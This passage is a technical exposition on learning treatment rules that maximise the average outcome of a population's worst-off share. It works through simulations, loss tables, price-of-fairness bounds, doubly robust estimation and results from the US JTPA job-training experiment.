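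The remaining source of conflict is a treatment that raises the average but widens the spread of outcomes among people with similar recorded characteristics, as in Qi and colleagues' two treatments for men, described earlier. Cui and colleagues simulate survival times with the same pattern for men and the opposite pattern for women. In their simulation, the rule that targets the bottom half switches the treatment that the mean-maximising rule assigns to each sex, and the bottom half's average is considerably lower under the mean-maximising rule.

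Qi and colleagues also report a 200-patient simulation in which their worst-off rule produced steadier outcomes at almost the same average. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between helping the worst-off and maximising the average than it seems, because in the model as printed, the steadier treatment also has the higher average. A mean-maximising rule with enough data would therefore choose it too.

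Only some versions of the objective depend on how much outcomes vary among people with the same characteristics. Burgh and Melo's version averages out this variation, so their mean-maximising and worst-off rules coincide when there are enough treatment places. *Estimation of Individualized Decision Rules Based on an Optimized Covariate-Dependent Equivalent* (2019) weighs the average against the lower tail separately for each set of characteristics. This protects a rich group from a risky treatment as much as a poor one, whereas a rule with a single cutoff η for the whole population ignores any risk that leaves outcomes above η.

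The remedies also differ. More places would ease rationing, and better information or a more flexible rule would help when the class of rules is too coarse. The spread among people who look alike will persist until someone finds a characteristic that predicts who responds badly.

### A simulated treatment that widens the spread

Fan and colleagues simulate a million people whose outcomes follow

Y = 20 + 3A + X − 5AX + (1 + A + 2AX)ε

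Here A is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, and X is an observed characteristic spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last term contains ε, a standard normal random number that nobody can predict. Setting A to 0 and then to 1 gives the following:

| | Average outcome | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 20 + X | 1 |
| Treated | 23 − 4X | 2 + 2X |

The average gain from treatment is 3 − 5X, which is positive when X is below 0.6. The policy class contains rules that treat everyone up to some threshold of X, and the mean-maximising rule sets that threshold at 0.6. No budget limits how many people can be treated. The best unrestricted rule is also a threshold, because as X rises, treated people's outcomes fall on average and become more spread out, while untreated people do better. Any difference between the mean-maximising rule and the rule that targets the worst-off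 share must therefore come from the spread in outcomes.

Consider people with X = 0.5. Treatment raises their average from 20.5 to 21 but triples their standard deviation from 1 to 3. Without treatment, one in ten of them ends up below about 19.2. With treatment, one in ten ends up below about 17.2. An agency concerned with the bottom tenth won't accept that for half a point on the average. At X = 0 the spread also widens, from 1 to 2, but the average rises by 3, and the level that one in ten falls below goes up from 18.7 to 20.4. The worst-off rule therefore still treats people with low X and stops much earlier than 0.6. Solving for the threshold and η together gives approximately these rules:

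| Share α | Treats X up to | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 21.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 21.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 20.9 |

The rule for the bottom tenth lowers the population average by about half a point, but it raises the average of the bottom tenth to about 18.8, from 17.5 under the mean-maximising rule. If the agency treated nobody, the bottom tenth would average about 18.7. The mean-maximising rule therefore leaves them more than a point worse off than no programme would, and nearly all of their gain under the rule for the bottom tenth comes from avoiding that harm.

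Fan and colleagues plot the outcome distributions that such rules produce. As α falls, the distribution narrows, with fewer very bad outcomes and fewer very good ones. They also compare the rule for the bottom tenth with rules that maximise the mean, the 10% quantile, and a Gini-based measure of welfare that gives more weight to people further down the ranking. The mean-maximising rule produces the widest distribution, followed by the Gini-based rule, the quantile rule and the rule for the bottom tenth.

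In this model, treatment produces both very good and very bad outcomes, so an agency that treats fewer people to avoid the very bad ones also gets fewer very good ones. If treatment instead narrowed the spread of outcomes, as insurance against a bad harvest does, the worst-off rule could treat more people than the mean-maximising rule, including some whose average outcome the treatment would lower.

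## How the loss grows when the wrong share is targeted

An agency may optimise its rule for the bottom quarter and later find that its minister cares about the bottom half. A loss table shows the welfare lost through each such mismatch. It has a row for each share of interest α and a column for each targeted share α', and each cell gives the fall in W_α when the best rule for α' is used instead of the best rule for α. Fan and colleagues present their estimates from the JTPA experiment in this way.

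The table below returns to the four people and the single treatment. Each cell shows W_α, with the loss in brackets.

| Share of interest | Target 0.25 (treat first) | Target 0.5 (treat second) | Target 0.75 (treat third) | Target 1 (treat fourth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 (0) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| 0.5 | 4.5 (0.5) | 5 (0) | 3 (2) | 3 (2) |
| 0.75 | 6.33 (1.67) | 6.67 (1.33) | 8 (0) | 5.33 (2.67) |
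| 1 | 9.75 (1.75) | 10 (1.5) | 11 (0.5) | 11.5 (0) |

The bottom row gives the efficiency costs, and the last column shows how much each worst-off group loses under the mean-maximising rule. A larger error does not always bring a larger loss. An agency interested in the bottom three-quarters loses 2.67 if it targets everyone, but only 1.67 if it targets the bottom quarter, although the second error is twice as large.

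### The two losses for a pair of shares

Let π and π' be the best rules for two shares, α and a larger share α'. Let R be the loss at α from using π', and R' the loss at α' from using π. A simple equation connects these two losses, which are in cells that mirror each other across the table's diagonal.

Write G_π(α) for α × W_α(π), the height of the generalised Lorenz curve. Then

αR = G_π(α) − G_π'(α)

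α'R' = G_π'(α') − G_π(α')

Adding the two lines and regrouping gives

αR + α'R' = [G_π'(α') − G_π'(α)] − [G_π(α') − G_π(α)]

Each bracket is the rise of one curve between α and α'. That rise equals the width of the band, α' − α, times the average outcome of the people ranked within it. So

αR + α'R' = (α' − α) × D

where D is the average outcome in the band under π' minus the average outcome in the band under π. The people in the band need not be the same under both rules.

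For α = 0.25 and α' = 1, the rules treat the first and the fourth person, respectively. The losses are 2 and 1.75, so the left side is 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 1.75 = 2.25. The top three outcomes are 4, 10 and 30 if the fourth person gets the treatment, and 5, 10 and 20 if the first person does. Their averages differ by 3, so the right side is 0.75 × 3, which is also 2.25.

Neither loss can be negative, because π and π' are the best rules for their own shares. D therefore can't be negative either, and neither term on the left can exceed the right side:

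R ≤ (α' − α)/α × D

R' ≤ (α' − α)/α' × D

The band contains the people who are in the broad target but not the narrow one. If both rules give the band the same average outcome, both losses are zero, so it doesn't matter which share the agency targets. If the broad rule is much better for the band, at least one of the losses must be large.

For a given D, both limits grow with the width of the band, and they differ by a factor of α'/α. In the example, the limit is 9 for the bottom quarter and 2.25 for the whole population, because the same total, (α' − α) × D, is divided among a quarter of the people in one case and among everyone in the other. Targeting too broadly when the true share is small therefore risks the greater loss per person.

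The actual losses are usually well below these limits, but they follow the same pattern in the example, where R is larger than R' for all six pairs of shares. They also follow it in Fan and colleagues' simulation, where using the wrong target lowers outcomes by about 1.3 points per person for the bottom tenth and about 0.5 for the whole population. The pattern would not hold if a rule raised the lowest outcome by a cent and cut all the others in half, because wrongly choosing that rule would do far more damage than wrongly rejecting it.

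The imbalance looks larger in percentages because the worst-off start from a lower average. If the agency targets everyone, the bottom quarter loses 2 out of 4, or 50%. If it targets the bottom quarter, the population loses an average of 1.75 out of 11.5, or 15%. The bottom quarter's total loss is smaller, however, at 2 for its one person compared with 7 for all four people.

To calculate D, an agency needs the outcome distributions under both rules. It can calculate a looser limit using only the outcomes of people whom the two rules treat differently. The sum αR + α'R' cannot exceed the average absolute difference between each person's outcomes under the two rules, because sorting two lists before comparing them never increases the total absolute difference. Suppose two training rules disagree about 5% of applicants, and training raises or lowers those applicants' earnings by an average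 of $2,000. The average absolute difference over all applicants is $100, so the bottom quarter can lose at most $100 / 0.25 = $400 per person from the wrong choice.

### Small errors when the rule shifts smoothly

In Fan and colleagues' simulation, treating everyone with X below a threshold c gives a population average of 20.5 + 3c − 2.5c². Any threshold other than the best one, 0.6, costs 2.5 × (0.6 − c)². Solving for the best threshold at several targeted shares gives the following losses for an agency whose true interest is the population average:

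| Targeted share | Error in the share | Threshold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, with a ratio between about 0.4 and 0.6 throughout. Targeting the bottom 90% instead of everyone leads to a loss of only 0.004 out of an average of 21.4.

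The loss grows roughly with the square of a small error in the share whenever the objective has a rounded peak and the best rule moves smoothly with the share. The slope is close to zero near the top of a rounded peak, so a small step away lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the step, and the step is roughly proportional to the error in the share. The equation for the two losses gives the same result. As the shares move closer together, the band narrows and the two rules become more alike, so α' − α and D both shrink in proportion to the error, and their product shrinks in proportion to the square of the error.

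The welfare lost from a given error still depends on how steeply welfare falls away from its maximum. In their analysis of sampling error, Fan and colleagues sometimes assume that welfare falls at some minimum rate as the rule and the cutoff η move away from the best pair. This gives a lower bound on the loss. An upper bound would require a limit on how steeply welfare falls.

### Small errors when the rule switches

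With four people and one treatment, the rule cannot shift smoothly. Only four choices exist, and each is best over a range of shares. At α = 0.5, treating the second person gives a Lorenz height of 2.5 and treating the third gives 1.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the next person in line has an outcome of 10 if the second person gets the treatment and 18 if the third does, so the gap of 1 closes at a rate of 8. The two choices tie at 0.5 + 1/8 = 5/8. The same calculation gives the other two switch points:

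| Targeted share | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 5/12 (about 0.42) | First person |
| 5/12 to 5/8 (0.625) | Second person |
| 5/8 to 19/20 (0.95) | Third person |
| Above 19/20 | Fourth person |

If the share of interest is 0.5, the agency can target any share from 0.42 to 0.62 without lowering the average outcome of the bottom half. If it raises the target one more percentage point, to 0.63, it treats the third person instead, and that average falls from 5 to 3, a 40% drop.

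If the share of interest is close to a switch point, targeting a share on the other side of that point causes little loss. For example, when the share of interest is 0.62, targeting 0.63 causes a loss of only about 0.06, because treating the second person and treating the third are almost equally good at 0.62. The loss is large when the share of interest lies well inside one range and the target lies in another.

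An agency with thousands of applicants and a linear score falls between these two cases. Its best rule typically changes in many small steps, but it can also jump if two quite different scores are nearly tied. The agency can find out whether its rule changes gradually or jumps by optimising for several shares around its intended share and checking who moves in or out of treatment.

### A guarantee for costs that fails for benefits

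When the outcome is harmful, the size of the error alone limits the loss. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) considers minimising the sum of the k largest harms, such as the days that a hospital's k worst-affected patients spend readmitted. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and the hospital cares about the worst 100 but optimises for the worst 110. Under any rule, the sum of the 110 largest day counts is between 1 and 1.1 times the sum of the 100 largest, so the best rule for the worst 110 leaves the worst 100 with at most 10% more days than the best rule for them would.

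The paper uses this property to build a short menu of rules, each optimised for a different k. If k grows by a factor of 1 + ε from one rule to the next, then for every k some rule on the menu is within that factor of the best, and the number of rules grows only logarithmically with the number of people. For 1,000 patients, ten rules, optimised for the worst-off 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, are enough to stay within a factor of two.

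This reasoning does not carry over to earnings or test scores. When the outcome is a cost, the people just outside the worst-affected group have lower costs than those inside it, so including them adds only modestly to the sum. But the people just above the bottom half have higher earnings than those below, with no upper limit, so their gains can outweigh any effect on the worst-off. In the four-person example, overshooting a share of 0.5 by slightly more than a quarter of its size caused a 40% loss, more than the guarantee for costs would allow.

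### Worst-case bounds on the price of fairness

Operations researchers have studied the most extreme error, in which the planner looks after only the single worst-off party but total welfare is the standard. They call the resulting loss the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair allocation) / highest possible total

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced this measure in 2011. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended it to a family of objectives with different degrees of aversion to inequality. At the extreme of that family, called max-min fairness, the planner makes the lowest outcome as high as possible. With n parties who could each reach the same maximum, their bound then becomes

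price of fairness ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

This is 11% for two parties, 36% for four, 67% for ten and 96% for a hundred.

A small communications network reaches the bound for three parties, a loss of 25%. It has two links, each with a capacity of 1. One user needs only the first link, another needs only the second, and a third needs both. The highest possible total is 2, with nothing for the third user. Max-min fairness gives each user a half, so the total falls to 1.5.

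Bertsimas and colleagues also measure how far the lowest outcome falls when the planner puts more weight on the total, and they call this loss the price of efficiency. In the network it is 100%, because the third user's capacity falls from a half to nothing. So even in this setting, where the bounds assume no data at all, maximising the total can reduce the lowest outcome by a larger percentage than protecting the worst-off can reduce the total.

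The setting resembles treatment rules in that one planner divides something scarce, efficiency means the sum of outcomes, and the planner cannot compensate the losers with cash. But several of the assumptions do not fit well.

One assumption is that every party could reach the same maximum. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, point out that analysts can rescale outcomes to make this true only when the numbers just express preferences. Years of life and sums of money are actual quantities, so they can't be rescaled this way. The four people don't meet the assumption, since their highest attainable outcomes are 5, 8, 18 and 30. Cao and colleagues derive the exact bounds for unequal maxima and find that the price of fairness is highest when one party could gain a lot and all the others very little. Their version of max-min fairness also compares each party's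 outcome with that party's own maximum, whereas W_α compares the outcomes themselves.

The bounds also assume that the planner can mix allocations, for instance by lottery, in which case they apply to expected outcomes. If a coin toss decides whether the first or the second person gets the treatment, the first person's expected outcome is 3.5. But W_α depends on the outcomes people actually get, and after the toss the lowest of these is either 4 or 2.

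The percentage loss also depends on baseline outcomes. A user in the network can end up with nothing, but the four people keep at least 36 between them whatever the agency does. Their highest possible total is 46, so no choice can lose more than 22% of it. Treating the first person adds 3 instead of 10, which loses 15% of the highest total but 70% of the possible gain. A percentage loss is therefore ambiguous without the total it refers to.

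With thousands of applicants, the bound on the loss is close to 100%, which gives an agency no practical guidance, but real losses can be far lower. Bertsimas and colleagues tested their objectives on two days of severe weather in the United States, with four airlines and about 4,000 flights a day. They measured each airline's benefit as its reduction in delay compared with current practice. Minimising total delay cut it by roughly 10%, but some airlines got no reduction. The fairer schedules cut total delay by slightly less.

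In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) model each person's value for each good as an independent random draw from the same distribution. They prove that if very high values are rare enough, the share of total welfare lost to max-min fairness goes to zero as the numbers of people and goods grow together. For 1,000 people, 1,000 goods and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula puts the worst-off person's value at about 0.993. Since nobody's value can exceed 1, the loss in total welfare is below 1%.

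When people's values for many different goods are drawn independently, nearly everyone can get a good that they value highly. But places on a training course are all alike, so an agency cannot find each applicant a place that suits her unusually well. If the poorest applicants gain least from training, they will gain least whichever place they get.

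## Learning the rule from data

The examples so far assumed that the agency knows everyone's outcomes with and without treatment. In practice, it has to estimate W_α for rules that nobody has tried. It could reweight the data, as in the background section, but that method relies entirely on the treatment probabilities, which the agency has to estimate unless it ran an experiment. Fan and colleagues combine the weights with predicted outcomes, and their estimate is accurate if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate.

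### The estimator step by step

For a given rule and trial cutoff η, the formula for W_α needs the average of min(Y − η, 0), which is minus a person's shortfall below η. Call this number her shortfall term. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Split the sample at random into several equal folds and set one aside.
2. Using only the other folds, estimate e(x), the probability that a person with characteristics x received the treatment. An experimenter already knows it and can skip this step.
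3. Using the same folds, estimate μ₁(x, η) and μ₀(x, η), the average shortfall terms of people with characteristics x with and without treatment. For μ₁, compute the shortfall term of every treated person and fit a model that predicts it from the characteristics. For μ₀, do the same with the untreated.
4. Use these estimates to score each person in the fold set aside. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
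5. Average the scores over the whole sample, and find the rule and the cutoff η that together give the highest average.

To score a person, write d for the treatment that the rule would give her, a for the treatment she actually received, y for her outcome and p_d for her estimated probability of receiving d. Then

score = η + (1/α) × { μ_d(x, η) + [1(a = d) / p_d] × [min(y − η, 0) − μ_d(x, η)] }

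The term 1(a = d) is one if a person received what the rule would give her and zero otherwise. So everyone contributes a prediction, and people whose treatment matches the rule also contribute a correction, which is the gap between their actual and predicted shortfall terms.

In one example, α = 0.25, η = $2,000 and the rule would offer the applicant training. The trial offered it with probability 2/3, and the model predicts a shortfall term of −$900.

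| What happened to her in the trial | Score |
|---|---|
| No offer | −$1,600 |
| Offer, then earned $500 | −$5,200 |
| Offer, then earned $10,000 | $3,800 |

The scores are meaningful only when averaged over many people. A single score does not estimate anyone's earnings, and dividing by α makes individual scores vary widely.

Statisticians call the use of folds cross-fitting. Without the folds, the corrections would be too small, because a flexible model predicts the outcomes it was fitted to better than new ones. Fan and colleagues use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but other methods would also work.

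### Why one accurate part is enough

Suppose the rule treats a group of people with identical characteristics, half of whom received the treatment in the data. Their true average shortfall term under treatment is −3. The analyst may predict −2, estimate the treatment probability as 0.4, or make both errors.

| Method | Only the prediction is wrong | Only the probability is wrong | Both are wrong |
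|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Weighting alone | −3 | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| Combined score | −3 | −3 | −3.25 |

If the probability is right, the corrections average −1 and cancel the prediction's error. The corrections average zero if the prediction is right, even if their weights are wrong. Statisticians therefore call the score doubly robust. If both the probability and the prediction are wrong, the remaining error is the prediction's error, 1, multiplied by the relative error in the weight, 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25.

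Because the two errors multiply, neither has to shrink quickly. Fan and colleagues assume that the prediction error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−a) and the probability error at least as fast as n^(−b), with a + b greater than 1/2. For example, both could shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4), so halving either error would take almost 16 times as much data. Their product would still shrink faster than ordinary sampling error, so it makes no difference in large samples.

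In an experiment like JTPA the probability is known, so even poor predictions cannot bias the estimate of a given rule's welfare, though better ones make it less noisy. Qi and colleagues' older method uses the weights alone and assumes an experiment. They suggest estimating the probabilities first when the data are observational, but errors in those probabilities would then directly affect the result, as in the second row of the table.

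Double robustness doesn't help if unconfoundedness fails. In the simulated population of Burgh and Melo, treatment harms the people with the lowest socioeconomic index, and people with larger unrecorded gains are more likely to take it up. An analyst who compares treated and untreated people with the same index overestimates the gains, most of all where the index is lowest, and misses the harm. When she targets the bottom quarter, she treats everyone with an index from 0 to 0.5. The bottom quarter then averages 1.325 instead of the attainable 1.361, and a larger sample does not close the gap.

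### Searching for the best rule

When the objective is the population average, the analyst can compute each person's score with and without treatment once, then compare rules by adding up the scores. For W_α, the scores also depend on η. The algorithm that Fan and colleagues published in October 2025 refits the prediction models for every trial value of η.

Searching for the best rule is also hard. With a linear eligibility score, a small change in the coefficients usually changes nobody's eligibility, so the estimate stays the same. It jumps when an applicant becomes eligible or ineligible. Methods that follow the slope uphill fail because the slope is zero almost everywhere. Qi and colleagues note that optimising over yes-or-no decisions like these is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is both fast and exact on every such problem.

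Fan and colleagues use simulated annealing, which starts from a set of coefficients and a cutoff and repeatedly tries a random change. It always accepts a change that raises the estimate, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it so that it can leave a peak that isn't the highest. The probability of accepting a worse result falls as the search goes on. In theory the method finds the highest peak if that probability falls infinitely slowly and the search never ends, so in practice the result is approximate.

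Qi and colleagues instead change the objective, replacing the jump from untreated to treated with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the eligibility score goes from −1 to 1. An applicant exactly on the eligibility line therefore counts as half treated. With this change, the function to be minimised can be written as one convex function minus another. At each step, the algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation, which leaves a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. The algorithm needs to try only the observed outcomes as values of η, because the objective is linear in η between neighbouring outcomes.

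This search is more systematic than annealing, but it can still stop at a rule that is not the best overall. Qi and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change the best rule when the eligibility score can take any form. If an agency can use only linear scores, the best rule for the smoothed objective may not be the best rule for the original one.

### How regret depends on the sample, the policy class and α

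The expected regret of a learned rule depends partly on how flexible the policy class is, because a flexible class can fit chance patterns in the data. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible division into treated and untreated.

The class of rules "treat everyone with earnings below some limit" has VC dimension 1. It can treat or not treat any one person, but with two people it cannot treat the richer without the poorer. A linear score in schooling and past earnings has VC dimension 3, because a straight line can separate any subset of three points in a triangle from the rest, but no set of four points allows every pattern of treatment. Adding the square and cube of schooling raises the VC dimension to 5. For decision trees, the VC dimension roughly doubles with each extra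 level.

Fan and colleagues prove that in large samples

expected regret ≤ C(α) × √(VC(Π) / n)

where VC(Π) is the VC dimension of the policy class and

C(α) = (30/α) √(Ξ + Ξ†) + 72 √( (K/α + 1)² + Ξ/α² )

√Ξ is the typical size of one person's estimated contribution below η, at the η where that size is largest. √Ξ† is the same quantity for the person's shortfall term without treatment. K is larger when some people were almost certain to be treated or almost certain not to be.

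The rate √(VC(Π)/n) is the same as Athey and Wager's for the population average, but the constant roughly doubles when α halves. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of relevant data, since the average of the worst-off quarter uses only about a quarter of the sample, or some 2,300 of the 9,223 JTPA applicants. The smaller sample explains only part of the increase. If outcomes are equally spread out, an average over a quarter of the sample has twice the standard error of an average over all of it, while the bound is about four times as high. The bound is conservative because Ξ allows for the worst possible η, even if outcomes below the actual cutoff are close together.

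The bound is also too high to be a useful estimate of regret in dollars. For 9,223 applicants and a linear score, √(VC(Π)/n) is 0.018, and C(0.25) is at least 408 × √Ξ, so the bound is more than seven times √Ξ. An agency can still use it to see how regret shrinks with more data.

Burgh and Melo obtain a similar result for their version of the objective. Their bound is proportional to 1/β, where β is their symbol for α. They assume the average outcome of each kind of person, with and without treatment, is known, so the only source of error is which people happen to be in the sample. They leave to future work the error from estimating those averages, which is the main problem Fan and colleagues' estimator addresses.

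Burgh and Melo estimate the averages in a simulation with 120 samples of each size, ranging from 250 to 10,000. At every size, regret was lowest for the rule that targets the population average, higher for the bottom half and highest for the bottom quarter, the order that 1/β predicts. Regret also fell faster than 1/√n. They explain that their policy class contains a limited number of rules, so little regret remains once the sample is large enough to identify the best one.

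Fan and colleagues prove a faster rate for policy classes in general, provided there is a unique best rule and welfare falls steadily as the rule and η move away from the best pair. If welfare falls with the square of the distance, and the analyst knows the true scores, regret shrinks like (VC(Π)/n)^(2/3), so eight times the data cuts the bound to a quarter. Qi and colleagues' bound for their smoothed method shrinks like n^(−1/3) at best, so eight times the data only halves it. Their benchmark is stricter, though, because they compare the learned rule with the best rule of any kind, not the best in a policy class.

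### Why the estimated welfare is too high

To test their estimator, Fan and colleagues needed a population in which they knew each person's earnings both with and without the offer. They trained a generative neural network on the JTPA data and used it to create a million synthetic applicants with both outcomes. Using a generator also made it harder to choose a population that suited their method.

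The true efficiency cost in this population is 2.0%, calculated from figures in the October 2025 version of the paper. The mean-maximising linear rule gives an average of $14,644, and the rule for the bottom quarter gives $14,346. The bottom quarter averages $1,119 under its own rule and $1,029, or 8.0% less, under the mean-maximising one.

They then drew 1,000 samples at each of three sizes and learned a linear rule from each sample, using the known treatment probability. The table shows the average amount by which the estimated W_α of the learned rule exceeded the true W_α of the best rule.

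| Share α | True value | Bias, n = 2,000 | Bias, n = 5,000 | Bias, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1,119 | $192 | $82 | $44 |
| 0.5 | $4,868 | $205 | $96 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $9,475 | $211 | $93 | $53 |

The estimates are too high because the analyst chooses the rule and estimates its welfare with the same data. Suppose two rules both have a true W_α of $1,119, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $100. If the analyst picks the rule with the higher estimate, that estimate will be $56 too high on average. With ten such rules, the highest estimate will be $154 too high on average. Cross-fitting does not prevent this, because it keeps a person's outcome out of her own prediction, but the outcome still affects which rule the analyst chooses.

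A larger sample reduces the bias by making each estimate more accurate and by leaving fewer inferior rules that could score highest by chance. When the sample grows from 2,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error falls by a factor of about 2.2, but the bias at α = 0.25 falls by a factor of 4.4. An agency with enough data could avoid this bias by learning the rule from one part of the sample and estimating its welfare from the rest, though the rule would be less accurate.

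In dollars, the bias is about the same for every α, and the random error is smaller for the worst-off. With 10,000 people, the estimates have a standard deviation of $95 at α = 0.25 and $129 at α = 0.8. Earnings cannot fall below zero, so the earnings of the bottom quarter lie close together. The 1/α in the regret bound does not account for this. Relative to what people earn, however, the estimates are less accurate for the worst-off. With 2,000 people, the bias is 17% of the true value at α = 0.25 and 2% at α = 0.8.

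In two further simulations, with invented formulas for the outcomes and samples of 300 to 1,500, the bias was small and often negative. The negative bias probably arose because simulated annealing often stopped before it found the highest estimate. Choosing the rule with the highest estimate can't explain it. When the treatment probability is known, the estimate for any fixed rule is right on average, so the highest estimate can't be too low on average.

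### Two confidence intervals

An agency may also want a confidence interval for W_α under the best rule in the class. The simpler of Fan and colleagues' two intervals is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It requires one combination of rule and cutoff to be clearly better than all others, so that in a large sample the learned rule is close to the best one and the estimate behaves like an ordinary average.

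If several rules tie for best, the estimate is the highest of several noisy averages, so its distribution is no longer normal and it is too high on average, as in the example with two rules. Ties are a realistic concern because, in the real JTPA data, a rule that offers training to 51% of applicants and another that offers it to 33% both have an estimated W of $918 at α = 0.3.

The second interval allows for ties. The analyst simulates sampling error by multiplying each person's deviation from the average score by a random number, which produces an artificial error for every combination of rule and η. She enlarges these errors, adds them to the original estimates and records how much the maximum changes. After many repetitions, she scales the changes back down and uses the 95th percentile of their absolute values as the margin of error.

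In a sample the size of JTPA, the enlarged errors are about ten times as large as real sampling error. Any rule whose estimate is fairly close to the highest can therefore come out highest in some repetitions, and the interval has to cover the errors of all these rules instead of just one. For the bottom quarter and linear rules in JTPA, the simpler interval runs from $439 to $622, while this one runs from $146 to $915, about four times as wide. The extra width doesn't prove that rules are tied, because the enlarged errors also let clearly worse rules come out highest.

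The same difficulty arises when the objective is the population average. Ye (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning*, gives the people in the sample random weights, finds the best rule for each set of weights, and uses the spread of the resulting welfare figures to measure uncertainty. In data from JTPA and from a trial of bednet subsidies, the median of these figures tended to be higher than the ordinary estimate. This is expected because each new set of weights allows a different rule to come out best by chance, so the median does not correct the upward bias.

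Fan and colleagues tested only the simpler interval on the synthetic population, because the second takes too long to compute thousands of times. At α = 0.25, the simpler interval contained the true value in 93.1% of samples of 2,000 and 94.9% of samples of 10,000, close to the intended 95%. The lowest rate across all the shares they tried was 91.8%.

These results are better than expected given the bias. At n = 2,000 the bias is $192 and the standard deviation of the estimates is $216. If the estimates were normally distributed and the standard errors matched that spread, the interval would contain the true value only about 86% of the time. The standard errors are therefore probably too large, which would make sense if several rules are nearly tied. In the example with two rules, each estimate has a standard deviation of $100, but the higher of the two has one of $83. The simpler interval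 seems to work partly because its extra width offsets the upward bias. Fan and colleagues take its performance as support for using it on the real JTPA data, which is reasonable if near-ties are about as common there as in the synthetic population.

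## The cost measured in a US job-training experiment

Fan and colleagues ran their estimator on the 9,223 adult applicants in the JTPA data and learned the best linear eligibility score for the worst-off 25%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 80%. Their October 2025 draft stopped there. Qi (2026), in *Essays on Causal Inference and Policy Learning*, adds a mean-maximising rule from the same estimator, which makes it possible to measure the efficiency cost. (Yuan Qi is one of Fan's co-authors, not the Qi of the 2019 paper on tail controls.)

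The table shows the estimated average of each worst-off share when nobody is offered training, when everybody is, and under the best linear rule for that share.

| Share α | No offers | Offers to all | Best linear rule | Applicants with an offer under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $377 | $451 | $531 | 35% |
| 0.3 | $696 | $839 | $918 | 51% |
| 0.4 | $1,648 | $1,947 | $2,038 | 82% |
| 0.5 | $2,981 | $3,419 | $3,525 | 83% |
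| 0.8 | $8,672 | $9,522 | $9,662 | 87% |
| 1 | $15,241 | $16,520 | $16,673 | 96% |

These are total earnings over 30 months, so $531 is about $18 a month. Under every rule, people in the bottom quarter had very little paid work in that time. Offering training to everyone is better than offering it to nobody, whichever worst-off share is targeted. Choosing recipients carefully raises the bottom quarter's average by another 18%, but the population's by only 1%.

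### Whom the rules select

Qi gives a formula for each rule. The rule for the bottom quarter offers training to applicants whose earnings in the previous year were below 634.22 × years of schooling − 6,371.58. An applicant with 12 years of schooling qualifies if she earned less than $1,239, and nobody with ten years or fewer qualifies. The next table gives the earnings limit under each rule at four levels of schooling.

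| Rule for | 8 years | 10 years | 12 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | No offer | No offer | $1,239 | $3,776 |
| Bottom 30% | $2,179 | $1,933 | $1,687 | $1,194 |
| Bottom 40% | $156 | $4,295 | $8,434 | $16,712 |
| Bottom 50% | $903 | $4,555 | $8,206 | $15,510 |
| Bottom 80% | $6,514 | $7,180 | $7,846 | $9,178 |
| Everyone | No limit | No limit | No limit | Offer only above $35,088 |

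The bottom-quarter rule selects people who completed at least 11 years of school but earned little or nothing in the year before they applied, so it doesn't favour the applicants with the least schooling. The rule for the bottom 30% is more generous to people with less schooling, and the rule for the bottom 40% reverses that. It would be odd if the best policy really changed direction twice as the target grew from 25% to 40%.

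Fan and colleagues repeated the exercise with a more flexible class of rules, whose scores also include the square and cube of schooling. In this class, the rule for the bottom 30% makes offers to 33% of applicants and, by its formula, to nobody with ten or fewer years of schooling. The linear rule includes many of those people, but the two rules tie at $918, so the data don't establish whether a rule for the bottom 30% should include applicants who left school early.

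The mean-maximising rule is much simpler and makes an offer to everyone except applicants with 16 or more years of schooling, about 4% of the sample. Leaving them out raises the population average by $153, which implies that an offer would lower their earnings by about $3,700 each. That harm is surprisingly large for an offer people can decline, and the group contains only about 380 people, so chance may explain much of it. Qi notes that the rule differs from the one Kitagawa and Tetenov learned from the same data and class of rules, because the two methods estimate welfare differently.

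The rule that targets the bottom quarter offers training to 35% of applicants. The estimates imply that extending offers to all applicants would raise the population's average earnings by $747 but lower the bottom quarter's average by $80. Places were unlimited and free in this exercise, so offering one to everyone would be best for any targeted share if the offers harmed nobody. Offers to the other 65% must therefore raise earnings on average but leave some people with less than they would otherwise have had.

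### The headline percentages

In the next table, each row follows one worst-off share across the six linear rules. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Share of interest | Rule for 25% | Rule for 30% | Rule for 40% | Rule for 50% | Rule for 80% | Rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **531** (47) | 525 (48) | 501 (43) | 495 (46) | 467 (41) | 453 (41) |
| 0.3 | 899 (66) | **918** (63) | 909 (63) | 897 (62) | 862 (58) | 843 (58) |
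| 0.4 | 1,945 (109) | 2,021 (105) | **2,038** (98) | 2,035 (100) | 1,993 (97) | 1,964 (95) |
| 0.5 | 3,331 (148) | 3,485 (141) | 3,522 (131) | **3,525** (128) | 3,493 (132) | 3,460 (124) |
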